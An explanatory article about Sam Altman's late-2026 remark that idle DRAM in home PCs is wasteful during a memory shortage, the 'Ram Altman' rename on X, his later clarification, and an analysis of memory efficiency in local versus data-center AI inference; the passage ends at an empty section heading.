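# Sam Altman's "Ram Altman" rename and his November 2026 reply to the backlash over PC memory

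## What did Altman say about memory in home computers, and why did it anger people?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In late October 2026, during a worldwide shortage of computer memory, he said on a podcast that it was "quite terrible" for so much of that memory to sit in home computers that barely use it. The remark angered PC owners, gamers and much of the technology press. Altman first replied on 3 November, writing on X that he wanted people to have plenty of memory and proposing to make more of it. On 4 November he briefly changed his profile name to "Ram Altman" and complained that people had taken him out of context.

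### Memory, and why AI at home needs so much of it

RAM, or random-access memory, is a computer's working memory. It holds whatever the computer is running, such as the operating system, open browser tabs and the current level of a game. Everything else stays on the drive until the owner opens it. The computer then copies it into RAM, because the processor can read RAM far faster than the drive. When RAM fills up, the computer moves data back and forth between RAM and the drive, which slows it down. Buyers therefore care a lot about how much RAM they have, measured in gigabytes (GB). A desktop PC for games often has 32 GB.

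Nearly all RAM is made of one type of chip, DRAM (dynamic RAM). It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks, so the chip has to refresh its contents many times a second, and it loses them at once when the power goes off. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, contrasts this with flash memory, used in USB sticks and phones, which keeps its data without power. Data centers also use DRAM. Their memory products differ somewhat from those in home computers, but the same few manufacturers supply both markets, so heavy buying in one can leave the other short.

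DDR5 is the current standard DRAM for desktop PCs. It comes as sticks, which are slim circuit boards that fit into slots inside the machine. Installing them takes a few minutes and no special skill. Shops mostly sell the sticks in matched pairs, so a "32 GB kit" usually means two 16 GB sticks. People who build or upgrade their own PCs buy memory separately and tend to remember what they paid for it.

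The last term is local inference. Inference means running a trained AI model to compute an answer to a user's question. ChatGPT runs in data centers that OpenAI uses, while local inference runs on the user's own computer, using a model whose files anyone can download. People like local inference because their questions stay private, it needs no subscription, and it works offline. But it takes a lot of memory, because a language model is a very large collection of numbers that the computer has to keep in fast memory to answer at a reasonable speed. A model of 30 billion numbers, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 15 GB before it processes a question, which is nearly half the memory of that 32 GB desktop. So people who want to run good models at home have a reason to buy more DRAM than they would need for games or office work.

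### The remark

Altman made the remark about memory on *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in an episode released on 29 October 2026. It came about 29 minutes in, according to *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*, a Tom's Hardware news report published the next day. That falls within "Compute", a twelve-and-a-half-minute chapter about the chips and data centers that AI runs on, which begins at 25:17 (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*).

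Altman began with the people who want to run AI at home. "A lot of people want local inference," he said, according to the transcription in White (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its “terrible to have everybody have a…”*, published on the games site FRVR. He said these people assume that open-source models on their own machines will solve the problem and make all the equipment in the data centers unnecessary.

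Altman then made the remark that angered people. "From a global allocation perspective," he said, it was "quite terrible" for everybody to have "a bunch of the world's limited supply of DRAM" in their own computer, "being used 5% of the time". He added that "you want maximum utilization in the cloud" in "this very supply-constrained environment", and that many people's intuition is the opposite. These quotations use the Tom's Hardware wording, which Holwerda (2026) reproduced in *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM* on the technology site OSnews. White's transcription has "everyone" instead of "everybody" and "constrained" instead of "supply-constrained", but the meaning is the same.

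Utilization here means the share of time that hardware spends doing useful work, and the cloud means data centers that people reach over the internet. The argument is that memory chips are scarce for now, and a chip in a home PC is idle for most of the day, while one in a data center can serve one user after another around the clock. The same number of chips would therefore do more work in data centers than in homes, and as long as the shortage lasts, every chip sitting idle at home is one that somebody else can't use.

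The 5% figure shows how large Altman thought the loss was. Five per cent of a day is 72 minutes. At that rate, a 32 GB kit does as much work over a day as 1.6 GB in constant use. *奥特曼，改名“内存曼”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, points out that Altman gave no source for the number. The argument depends on the shortage at least as much as on the percentage, because if memory were plentiful, a stick sitting idle at home would not deprive anyone else of memory.

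### What memory cost that autumn

The people who heard this had just watched memory become very expensive. According to 新智元, a 32 GB DDR5 kit that cost a little over $70 in the autumn of 2025 cost nearly $450 by the end of October 2026. A faster 64 GB kit had gone up by 485%, to more than $1,100, which implies a price of about $190 a year earlier. The article doesn't identify the kits or the shops, or give a source for the prices. Memory prices also vary a good deal with speed and brand, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The two increases are consistent with each other, though, at roughly sixfold each, from $2 or $3 a gigabyte to between $14 and $17.

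The same article also cited forecasts from the bank JPMorgan and the research firm Gartner. JPMorgan estimated that DRAM prices would rise by more than 400% in total between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026. Gartner expected the average PC to sell for 17% more in 2026 than the year before, with memory going from 16% to 23% of the cost of its parts. Even Apple, which buys on an enormous scale, called the rise in memory prices unprecedented.

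The Gartner numbers show a much smaller increase than the sixfold rise, which helps explain who was angriest. If the other parts of a PC cost the same as before, a move from 16% to 23% means that manufacturers were spending a bit under 60% more on the memory in each machine. Large manufacturers buy under contract and can fit less memory, so the full retail increase probably never reached them. People who bought a complete PC paid about a sixth more, while those who bought the sticks separately paid about $380 more for the same 32 GB. The second group includes most people who build gaming PCs and many who run AI models at home, the people Altman was talking about.

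They also blamed AI companies. White opened by saying that many consumers could no longer afford PCs, consoles or phones because AI data centers were buying up the memory. Micron, a major memory manufacturer, had announced that it was leaving the consumer market and had described the needs of AI data centers as essential. OpenAI was among the largest prospective buyers, having signed letters of intent, which are usually nonbinding, for as much as 40% of the world's DRAM output. An economist could have made Altman's point about idle chips and annoyed almost no one, but Altman seemed to be complaining about the memory other people had while his own company was seeking a large share of the supply.

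### The first reaction

The headlines that followed were shorter and harsher than Altman's remark, as the Tom's Hardware report of 30 October shows. Altman had used "quite terrible" to describe a limited supply of memory being spread across everybody's computers and used 5% of the time. The report's opening paragraph applied the phrase to local inference "and, by extension," to people having DRAM at home. The words "by extension" show that the reporter added this step. The headline left the step out and said it was "quite terrible" for your PC to have RAM, although its second half added that data centers offer better utilization. The full quotation appeared further down in the report.

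Other outlets went further. On the same day, White wrote that Altman thought it worse for everyday people to have "any DRAM at all" than to go without affordable computers, and that he regarded 32 GB in a home PC as close to greed. *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM in your own computer* (Moon, 2026), published on the technology site Engadget on 31 October, introduced the idea of hoarding, though the summary beneath the headline kept the point that people barely use the memory. Windows Central's *You don't hate him enough* put a personal insult before Altman's name and described him as objecting to PCs and Xboxes with RAM "that could be used for AI". Holwerda filed the OSnews item under "Technofascism". Its title, about Altman wanting to take your RAM, attributes a plan to him, but the sentences quoted below it contain only a judgement about where scarce chips get the most use.

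Much of the public response was mockery. TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'* borrowed a slogan of American gun owners, as if someone powerful were coming to confiscate people's memory sticks. Holwerda announced a plan to install a 32-bit operating system on a laptop with 64 GB of RAM, "just because I can". Without a certain extension, such a system can use at most 4 GB, so the other 60 GB would sit unused. On X, 新智元 found a mock "Sam Altman Foundation" to which people could donate their sticks, and Halloween sweets labelled to look like memory. Some users pasted the same question under every one of Altman's posts: then why do you want my RAM? When Altman wrote that humans must keep control of superintelligent AI and of their own future, people asked whether they could have their memory back first. These are examples from people who chose to post, so they cannot show how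 many PC owners were angry and how many were enjoying themselves.

Some of the objections were serious. GamesRadar+'s *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5% of the time* disputed the 5% figure on behalf of PC gamers. White described a worry that, some 55 years after the first personal computer, high prices will push people from owning computers to renting computing power from large companies. Later in the interview, Altman had discussed Jalapeno, a processor that OpenAI is designing with the help of AI, and said that in a world short of silicon "we all have a shared interest" in what AI might discover about making better chips. White asked what the point of such hardware would be if ordinary people do not get to own it.

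That worry applies even if the 5% figure is correct. A person can accept that memory at home is idle for most of the day and still want it there, just as people keep their own cars and books, because it is available whenever they want it and nobody else sets the terms. Altman had judged home memory by how much work it does for the world as a whole, while many of those who replied judged it by its use to its owner, so even an accurate utilization figure could not have settled the disagreement.

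By 3 November, Elon Musk, who runs the rival AI developer xAI, had also joined the mockery, Moore (2026) reported for TechRadar in *'The people deserve to have their RAM too!' Elon Musk mocks OpenAI*.

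## How did Musk's jab lead to the name "Ram Altman"?

"The people deserve to have their RAM too!" Musk wrote on X, above a still of Christoph Waltz in *Inglourious Basterds* (2009) as a German officer who hunts for Jews hiding in occupied France. In the caption, the officer asks whether the people in front of him are keeping back DRAM that belongs to the cloud, according to *Musk phản bác Altman, nói mọi người cũng cần có RAM* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site VnExpress. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk mocks OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's claim* similarly describes the picture as a search for people hiding memory sticks. Musk did not name Altman in the post, 新智元 noted, but everyone knew whom he meant.

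VnExpress dates Musk's post to 2 November. That is probably the date in Vietnam, and in the United States it was more likely still 1 November. The site published its report at 4 p.m. Hanoi time on 2 November, which was 4 a.m. in New York. If it used the Vietnamese date, Musk posted between noon on 1 November and 4 a.m. on 2 November, New York time. Twelve of those sixteen hours fall on 1 November, and the other four are in the middle of the night.

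Musk continued in the replies, posting a crying-with-laughter emoji under a meme whose maker told Altman that they used 64 GB of RAM to play *Roller Coaster Tycoon*, a 1999 theme-park game that never needed a powerful computer. When another user called Altman an idiot over the podcast remark, Musk replied with a word that VnExpress translates as "Really?" and 新智元 as "Seriously." The English was probably "Seriously", which could express disbelief at what Altman had said or agreement with the insult.

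Musk and Altman have been quarrelling for years. Musk wanted control of OpenAI in 2017, Altman refused, and Musk left the following year. He later founded xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. He also sued OpenAI and Altman for $134 billion and lost. So he had reasons unrelated to memory prices to enjoy Altman's trouble.

Musk was also an odd person to speak up for people who can't afford RAM, because his company draws on the same limited supply of DRAM as OpenAI. In September he said that Colossus 2, his data center in Memphis, held more than 550,000 AI chips. VnExpress puts their memory at an estimated 147 petabytes, as much as in about 9 million laptops with 16 GB each. That comes to about 267 GB a chip, or more than eight of the 32 GB kits that had become so expensive. Nvidia packages roughly that much memory with each of these chips, so the estimate probably leaves out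 the servers' other memory. An older site, Colossus 1, has about 230,000 more chips and mostly runs Claude, the AI model of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

None of this makes the slogan wrong, and it persuaded at least one sceptic. Moore wrote "For once, Musk is right" beneath the headline of a TechRadar article on 3 November. But Musk had not said where scarce chips should go, or offered to buy fewer of them.

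Altman had not answered Musk when VnExpress published its report, and the rename two days later was a reply to somebody else. 新智元 reports that Musk was the first to attack, which is also wrong, because the press and many PC owners had been mocking the remark since 30 October. Musk probably spread an existing joke on a network where he has an enormous following. By the evening of 3 November, people were making the joke under Altman's posts regardless of topic.

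### Election night on X

The rename began with a post Altman made on 3 November, while Americans were following the midterm election results. He wrote that people should not "cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should limit how AI develops. In *Sam Altman Makes Weird Tweet After Bruising Midterm Results*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann (2026) took the post as an early attempt to win over the Democrats, who were on their way to a sweep of Congress. Tangermann adds that dozens of ballot measures that day called for more restrictions on data centers, which made it a bad time for the head of an AI company to be arguing about who gets the world's memory chips.

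People replying to Altman's post brought up memory, which he had not mentioned. The post had more than 6 million views and 3,000 comments after half a day, according to VnExpress' *CEO OpenAI đổi tên tài khoản X thành 'Ram Altman'* (2026). A commenter, birdabo, asked Altman why he wanted their RAM, and he answered that he wanted people to have plenty of it.

Another user called Altman over as one might call a cat, and posted a picture of a trail of memory sticks leading to a cardboard box, propped up to drop on whoever followed the trail. 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news portal, describes the post in *奥特曼回应内存分配言论争议* (2026), its summary of a Business Insider report.

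Then a user called jestermolecule asked whether Altman could change his name on X to "Ram Altman". Altman answered "ok yeah" and changed it.

Altman changed only his X display name, the label that appears on his profile and above each post in larger type than his handle, @sama. Users can edit their display name in a few seconds. The handle is the account's address, and Altman left it alone, so links to his account and posts kept working. X also puts the current display name on old posts, so once he changed it back, "Ram Altman" disappeared from everything he had written that night, except in screenshots.

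### Timing the exchange

News reports put the rename on election night or on 4 November, depending on where the reporter was. The posts' ID numbers are better evidence, because X builds the time of posting into them. Each ID begins with a count of milliseconds since a moment in November 2010, followed by 22 binary digits that distinguish posts made in the same millisecond. Dividing the ID by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the fraction removes those digits. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts the result to milliseconds since the start of 1970, which is how computers usually store dates.

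For Altman's "ok yeah", the sum goes like this:

```
2117845542021808438 / 4,194,304     = 504,933,724,885
504,933,724,885 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,793,768,699,542
```

The last figure is half a second before 05:05 UTC on 4 November 2026. (The count starts on 4 November 2010, so the reply came sixteen years later to the day.) The same sum works for the other posts of that night:

| Post | Number | UTC, 4 November | New York |
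| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman on control of the future | 2117794005165748448 | 01:40 | 8:40 p.m., 3 November |
| Altman: "ok yeah" | 2117845542021808438 | 05:05 | 12:05 a.m., 4 November |
| Altman's complaint about context | 2117846298472886419 | 05:08 | 12:08 a.m., 4 November |
| A joke from India about the new name | 2117868375712096702 | 06:36 | 1:36 a.m., 4 November |

Altman agreed to the new name almost three and a half hours after the post on AI, and three minutes later he complained that people had taken him out of context. It was just after midnight in New York but 9:05 p.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so 4 November and "election night" can both be right. خبرني's *ألتمان يغير اسم حسابه على إكس إلى Ram Altman* (2026), a Jordanian news item that goes back to a report in The Verge, reports that Altman spent election night defending his position on memory.

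The calculation dates only the posts, because changing a display name doesn't generate a number. VnExpress reports that Altman replied quickly and then changed his display name, so a reasonable estimate for the rename is a few minutes after midnight in New York.

### Ram and RAM

It was 10:35 a.m. in India when Altman said yes, and the new name had a second meaning there. Ram is a Hindu god and the prince at the centre of the epic *Ramayana*. A big-budget film of the epic was due in cinemas the next day, 5 November, and Diwali, when many Hindus celebrate Ram's return from exile, fell on 8 November. Nothing suggests that Altman knew of the coincidence.

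Indian users joked that Altman was secretly promoting the film, or had become one of its producers. The Mumbai newspaper Free Press Journal collected several of these jokes in *Sam Altman Becomes ‘Ram Altman’ On X, Sparks Ramayana Memes* (2026). One user called the rename great news for the film's makers, and another asked whether the handle should now be "Rama". An account called ThedatagGuy posted the joke in the table above about an hour and a half after Altman's "ok yeah". Within four hours of the reply, Баюшкина (2026) reported the Diwali version in the Moscow newspaper Izvestia, in *Сэм Альтман сменил имя в X на Ram Altman после спора*.

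Other people stayed with the original complaint. One of them reportedly made a tool that emails Altman about the unused memory in a person's PC, as a literal response to the podcast argument that idle RAM at home is a loss to the world.

### Eleven hours at most

By 11 a.m. in New York on 4 November, the profile read "Sam Altman" again, according to Business Insider as cited by 凤凰网科技. Drawing on The Verge, خبرني also reports that Altman went back to his usual name. Since 11 a.m. was 10 hours and 55 minutes after "ok yeah", "Ram Altman" lasted at most about eleven hours.

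It is hard to tell how much less. The latest of the Indian posts that Free Press Journal linked to has a number that dates it to 10:28 UTC, more than five hours after the rename. People were still talking about the name then, but they could have been joking about a screenshot. VnExpress published its report at 14:21 UTC and also didn't mention a reversal. That is weak evidence too, because a reporter who had seen the new name that morning had little reason to check again.

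Several outlets did in fact miss the change back:

- Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman renames himself 'Ram Altman' on X after facing backlash* (2026) appeared at 11:37 a.m. New York time on 4 November, at least 37 minutes after the old name had returned, with a headline and summary that mention only the rename.
- Bhardwaj (2026), in *Sam Altman becomes 'Ram Altman' on X after backlash over RAM comments*, wrote for IBTimes India at 12:04 p.m. that Altman "has changed his display name", as if the new one were still there.
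- 新智元 was much further out. Its article carries the date 7 November and tells readers that Altman has "just now" changed his name and that only "Ram Altman" is left on X. By then the old name had been back for at least 56 hours.

The last of these is probably an old text with a new date. The article says the affair grew from the 29 October podcast in only six days, which points to 4 November, when the rename really was news. A reader who came across it on the 7th could have known that only by looking at Altman's profile.

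凤凰网科技 reported that Altman's reason for changing the name back was unclear and that OpenAI had declined to comment. He may have thought that the joke had gone on long enough, or that the chief executive of a company with a good deal of serious business on X should appear there under his own name.

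## Was the remark taken out of context, and did Altman take it back?

Altman's complaint that the remark was taken out of context was fair for the headlines but weak for the articles beneath them. He never withdrew the remark, but he did add to it. On election night he wrote that he wanted everyone to have plenty of memory, and in an interview on 16 November he conceded that efficiency might not be the right basis for deciding who gets it.

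### The posts on X

TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals*, published on 5 November, has the quote "I want you to have so much RAM" in its headline. The quote is almost certainly Altman's answer to birdabo, the commenter who asked him on election night why he wanted their RAM. Other accounts of that answer have the same content, and the word "you" makes sense in a reply to one person. If so, Altman wrote it on the evening of 3 November, New York time, in the replies to his post on superintelligence. He denied, in a friendly way, that he wanted other people's memory, and did not address the podcast argument.

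He gave a longer explanation just after midnight in New York, around the time he renamed himself "Ram Altman". "I actually do want the world to have tons of memory," he wrote, and he wanted people to put "as much as they want in their computers", according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy…"*. He complained that people had taken him out of context, called the framing "fucking annoying", and said he had long argued for producing more memory.

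None of this contradicts the podcast. To take the remark back, Altman would have had to give up part of it, for example by saying that home memory is busier than he had claimed, that data centers make no better use of it, that "terrible" was too strong, or that hours of use are the wrong way to judge who should have memory. He said nothing of the kind in these posts. He kept his original claim and added a wish that people could not have learned about from the podcast quotation, so "clarification" is a more accurate description than TechRadar's, which was that he had tried to "walk back" the comments.

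### A claim about scarcity and a wish for plenty

The claim and the wish are both about how much memory people should have at home, so they are easy to confuse. The claim is that while memory is scarce, the world gets the most out of it by sharing it in the cloud. The wish is that memory will stop being scarce, so that everyone can have plenty. The wish doesn't retract the claim. Similarly, a mayor can call private swimming pools a terrible use of water during a drought and still hope that the reservoirs will fill up so everyone can go swimming.

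A little algebra makes the same point. Suppose the world has T gigabytes of memory, of which H are in home computers and the rest in data centers. Home memory does useful work for a share *u* of the time, and data-center memory for a share *v*. Then:

```
work done                          = H × u + (T − H) × v
gain from moving 1 GB to the cloud = v − u
```

Altman claims that *v* is much larger than *u*. On the podcast he put *u* at 5%, and in the later interview he described an ideal in which shared memory works 100% of the time. With those figures, each gigabyte that moves from a home to a data center adds the equivalent of 0.95 GB in constant use, though real data centers may fall well short of 100%. Altman also wants a larger *T*. But *T* doesn't appear in the second line, so someone can want as much memory as factories could make and still think that each existing gigabyte would be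 used more in the cloud.

The claim and the wish do conflict in the present, though. If people put as much memory as they wanted in their computers during the shortage, H would go up while T stayed about the same, which is exactly what Altman had called terrible. The two fit together only if the wish is about a later time, when supply has grown. His wording suggests that he meant it that way, since "tons of memory" for the world comes first and the well-filled computers come second. On that reading he is consistent, but the wish was little help to somebody looking at a $450 memory kit that week, which may be why a friendly post did so little to calm people down.

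### What the headlines left out

A quotation is out of context if restoring the missing words would change how a sensible reader understands it. A writer quoting Altman's remark could omit that he was talking about a shortage, that he had just been discussing people who want to run AI models at home, and that he was judging "from a global allocation perspective", which limits his verdict to one point of view.

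The headlines lost most of this. Among the exceptions is Taniguchi (2026), in *OpenAI アルトマンCEO「PCに大量のRAMを搭載するのは問題」と発言*, a Japanese report that the trade site GameBusiness.jp carried on 1 November. The second half of its headline explains that Altman preferred using memory around the clock in the cloud to using it for local AI, and the summary adds that the remark came up when the conversation had turned to local AI reducing the need for data centers. Here is how that headline compares with six others:

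| Headline | The shortage | AI at home | Data centers or the cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom's Hardware, "quite terrible" for your PC to have RAM | no | no | yes |
| Moon, on hoarding RAM | no | no | no |
| Taniguchi | no | yes | yes |
| Holwerda, on taking your RAM | no | no | no |
| Moore, on Musk's mockery | no | no | no |
| TechRadar, "cold, dead hands" | yes | no | yes |
| GamesRadar+, on gaming PCs and the 5% | no | no | no |

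Only one of the seven headlines mentions the shortage, only one mentions AI at home, and none mentions the global perspective. Seven headlines are too few to give a rate for the whole press, but some are from the best-known technology sites in English, and many people on X would have seen little more than a headline. Moore's headline is the furthest from what Altman said. It says he called "people owning home PCs with RAM" "terrible", and since every PC has RAM, that amounts to an objection to home computers, which Altman never made.

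The omission of AI at home matters because the remark makes much more sense with it. Someone who buys an extra 15 GB of memory to hold the 30-billion-number model from the earlier example, and asks it questions for 72 minutes a day, uses that memory 5% of the time. A data center could answer the same questions with memory that serves other people for the rest of the day. But a game needs memory close to the processor and graphics card running it, so memory in a distant data center is no substitute unless the whole game runs there too. GamesRadar+ attacked the remark by applying the 5% to gaming PCs, where it is weakest and where Altman perhaps hadn't meant it to apply.

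Altman's own wording is part of the reason for that. He started with people who want local inference, then said "everybody" and "their own computer" without saying that he still meant only the machines that run AI. A listener who heard the whole passage could reasonably have taken it either way.

The complaint is much weaker against the articles themselves, because the sentence that everyone quoted includes the words "limited supply". Moon kept those words in the summary under the hoarding headline, and Holwerda printed three full sentences from Altman that mention the shortage twice. Anyone who read that far saw that Altman was talking about a shortage, and also saw his own words "quite terrible" and "maximum utilization in the cloud". The missing context narrows the remark to a period of shortage, and perhaps to one kind of user, but it does not remove the harsh word or the preference for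 data centers, which were what people were angry about.

On 5 November TechRadar introduced the podcast quotation with the words "For full context", but replaced the part about memory "being used 5% of the time" with an ellipsis. The cut makes Altman seem to object to people owning memory, when he was objecting to memory sitting idle, a more ordinary complaint. The same article opened by tying the shortage to the data centers that "his company wants to build". That link was fair to raise, given how much memory OpenAI was seeking, but it isn't the reason Altman gave.

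The rest of the episode doesn't excuse the remark either. Altman said "quite terrible" about half an hour in. Earlier, according to the transcript that Cheeky Pint published, he criticised his own industry for failing to explain why AI is worth its potential downsides. He said that people who hear AI companies talk see a future with no job and no "control, or choice, or freedom". He also remembered getting his first computer with an internet connection, and talked happily about children making their own video games. So he understood the fear that his remark about memory was about to set off, and he was plainly fond of people making things on computers, but he didn't connect any of this to memory.

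### The Semafor interview

Altman returned to the subject on Monday 16 November, when Reed Albergotti interviewed him at Silicon Valley & The World, an event run by the news organisation Semafor. Memory was a small part of the conversation. *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web, led with whether Jensen Huang should return to the chip company Nvidia, and also covered OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. *Sam Altman Says PC Owners Should Have Plenty of RAM* (Kicevski, 2026), published two days later, includes the video of the conversation, and GamesRadar+ quoted the passage on memory at length.

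He began with the wish, saying "I want people to have a lot of RAM", and called home tinkering "great". He also said that "everybody should buy a lot of RAM", then immediately corrected this to "be able to buy a lot of RAM". If everybody had bought a lot of RAM that November, the shortage would have worsened and more memory would have sat idle at home. For everybody to be able to buy it, supply would have to grow and prices would have to fall, which is what he had wished for on election night.

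Altman's correction was lost in translation in a Chinese report by IT之家 (IT Home), republished as 新浪网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼重申：我真希望所有人都能有大量内存* (2026). The report has him saying that everyone should buy a lot of memory for their own computer, and omits his defence of the podcast remark, which came next. It therefore gave readers only the kinder part of his answer, whereas the October headlines had given only the harsher part. Bentley (2026), in PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says he reckons people should have RAM, actually*, was more careful, writing that the new statement came weeks after Altman had been "seeming to say the opposite". The word "seeming" is accurate because the opposite would be that people shouldn't have much RAM even when it is plentiful, and Altman had never said that.

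Altman then told Albergotti that people had "misinterpreted" the podcast remark, although there was "a true part of it". On X, he had complained of being taken out of context, which blamed the people who quoted him. The new complaint is slightly different and easier to defend, because people can misinterpret even a complete quotation, and many who had read the whole sentence still concluded that he wanted their memory sticks.

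The true part was the efficiency argument, which he had made in October and restated in the interview nearly three weeks later. He said that if the shortage was going to last, the optimal thing would be to "share this memory and have it working 100% of the time", when otherwise it would be "sometimes off in someone's edge device" (a computer at the user's end of the network, such as a PC or a phone).

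He did make the point more carefully in his reply. On the podcast he mentioned the shortage mid-sentence, but in the reply he put it first, as an "if". He also replaced "quite terrible" with a description of what would be "optimal". In the passage that GamesRadar+ quotes, he replaced the 5% figure for how much people use their memory at home with "sometimes off", which is much easier to defend.

His treatment of local AI changed more. In October he said that people who want to run models at home had their intuition backwards. At Semafor he listed "people having their own at-home inference" among the "other tradeoffs", as something that might count against sharing.

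Altman then came closest to retreating when he said that optimal use of the limited supply "maybe is not the reason to make the decision". Kicevski paraphrased this as saying that efficiency alone should not determine how the supply is allocated, which is firmer than Altman's "maybe". In October, Altman had said that memory at home is mostly idle and called that terrible. His judgement relied on an unstated assumption that scarce memory should go wherever it gets the most use. In his reply, he kept the claim about idle memory but softened the assumption. This is the only part of the reply that can fairly be called a walk-back.

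Kicevski reports that Altman also recalled warning years ago of a "huge squeeze on memory", and that he guessed DRAM prices had gone up fivefold or sevenfold, though he said he didn't know the exact figure. His guess was close, since the retail kits described earlier had gone up about sixfold. The warning fits with his claim on X that he had long argued for more production. But predicting a squeeze is not the same as calling for more factories, and a company that expects a squeeze also has a reason to reserve its own supply early.

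The concession brought Altman closer to his critics than any of the jokes had. Many of them had always judged memory in home computers by how useful it was to its owner, and by mid-November he was willing to say they might have a point.

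## Is memory better used when it is shared in data centers?

EconoTimes' *Altman Calls for Fuller Cloud Memory Use as DRAM Supply Tightens* (2026) noted the day after the podcast that Altman had not explained how he measured the 5%. At Semafor he made the same argument without the number. The argument is sound for running AI models, where sharing can cut the memory needed many times over. It is much weaker for the other things people do with a PC, and data centers also leave plenty of their own memory idle.

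### What the 5% might measure

Altman could have meant the share of time a PC spends running AI, the share of its memory that programs occupy, or the share of time it is switched on. These measures give very different numbers for the same PC.

Reading the 5% as time spent running AI fits the conversation best, because Altman had just been talking about local inference. On that reading, 5% is a lot. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a PC with a suitable chip can run a large model at nearly 20 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that speed, 72 minutes, or 5% of a day, produces about 86,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Few people who only chat with a model would use that much every day, though someone who leaves an AI agent working in the background could use far more.

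If the 5% figure is the share of memory that is occupied, it can't be right for a running computer. On a 32 GB desktop, 5% is 1.6 GB, and Windows 11 alone requires at least 4 GB. Occupied memory is also a poor measure of useful work, because operating systems fill spare RAM with recently opened files in case the owner wants them again.

If Altman meant the time a PC is switched on, 5% is 8.4 hours a week. That is far too low for an office computer, which might be on for 40 hours (24%), but believable for one used only for games in the evening. His phrase "sometimes off" at Semafor suggests that he did mean this.

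GamesRadar+ called the figure "dangerously inaccurate" and joked that anyone who put RAM in only 5% of their gaming PCs wouldn't get far. The objection rebuts the idea that games leave memory mostly empty, but not a figure for the share of time that memory is in use. Someone who plays a demanding game for two hours a day may fill the memory completely while playing and still use it only 8% of the time. The writer also conceded that Altman probably wasn't thinking of active gamers and more likely meant old or unused computers.

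A fairer overall measure is the share of the day a PC is on multiplied by the average share of its memory in use during that time. A PC that is on for a fifth of the day, with 8 GB of its 32 GB occupied, uses 5% by this measure. So Altman's number is plausible as an average over many home computers, but without a measurement it is only a guess.

### Why one copy of a model can serve many people

The efficiency argument would hold even if the percentage were different, because much of the saving comes from the way language models work and doesn't depend on how long PCs sit idle.

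The numbers that make up a model, called its weights, don't change while it answers questions, so a data center can load them into memory once and use them for many people at the same time. People who run the same model at home each need a separate copy in memory.

Sharing a copy of a model helps mainly because people don't have to take turns using it. To produce each token, the processor has to read the weights it needs from memory. For a single user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic that follows, so most of the processor's computing power goes unused. With batching, the data center processes many people's requests together, so the processor can read the weights once and apply them to everybody's next token.

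LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) shows how much batching can help. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, and the engineers ran it on Nvidia H20 GPUs (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models). With one request at a time, a server with eight GPUs produced at most 271 tokens a second, or 34 per GPU. In a larger group of servers, with 32 requests per GPU, each GPU produced 703 tokens a second, about 21 times as many. Batching doesn't explain the whole gain, because the two setups also divided the model among the GPUs differently. Each user gets fewer tokens in the larger group, about 22 a second instead of 271, but that is still about the speed of the PC in the earlier example.

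Batching also saves energy. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) found that, in models of an older design, processing eight requests together instead of one at a time cut the energy per token by about 84% for short texts and 67% for longer ones.

Each person does add some memory that nobody else can share. For every token in a conversation, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it will need again for every later token. It stores them in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the formula for the size of this cache, here for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights:

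```
bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number
                = 2 × 80     × 8               × 128       × 2
                = 327,680
```

The 2 at the start counts keys and values. Layers are the stages that a token passes through, and heads are the parallel parts of a layer that compare the token with earlier ones. A 2,000-token conversation takes about 0.66 GB, compared with 140 GB for the weights. The size per token depends heavily on the model's design. According to Zhao and colleagues, the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 needs 516 KB per token, while DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, compresses its cache to 70 KB per token.

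If *m* people use a model at the same moment, with weights of size W and a cache of size C each, separate copies need *m* × (W + C) of memory. A shared copy needs only W + *m* × C. For 100 people using Llama-3-70B, that gives:

| Length of each conversation | Cache per person | 100 separate copies | One shared copy | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.66 GB | 14,066 GB | 206 GB | 68-fold |
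| 8,000 tokens | 2.6 GB | 14,262 GB | 402 GB | 35-fold |
| 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | 18,194 GB | 4,334 GB | 4-fold |

These savings somewhat overstate the cloud's advantage, because hardly anyone would load 140 GB of weights at home instead of using a smaller or compressed model. Still, the table shows that the savings depend heavily on conversation length. Most requests are short. *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) reports that 80% of requests in a dataset from Microsoft's Azure cloud fit within 2,000 tokens, and 95% within 8,000. But an agent working through a large collection of documents or code can need far more. At a million tokens, the eight-GPU server that LMSYS tested had room for only one request, so users could not share it.

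A measurement on much smaller hardware is consistent with the top of the table. In *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025), a DeepSeek model that took up 47.1 GB served 128 short requests at once in a total of 57.2 GB, so the requests added about 10 GB, or 80 MB each. A separate copy of the model for each request would have brought the total to about 6,000 GB, more than 100 times the 57.2 GB used. With a Llama model, going from 32 to 128 simultaneous requests tripled output but raised the time to finish an answer from 10 to 22 seconds.

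### How large a shared pool has to be

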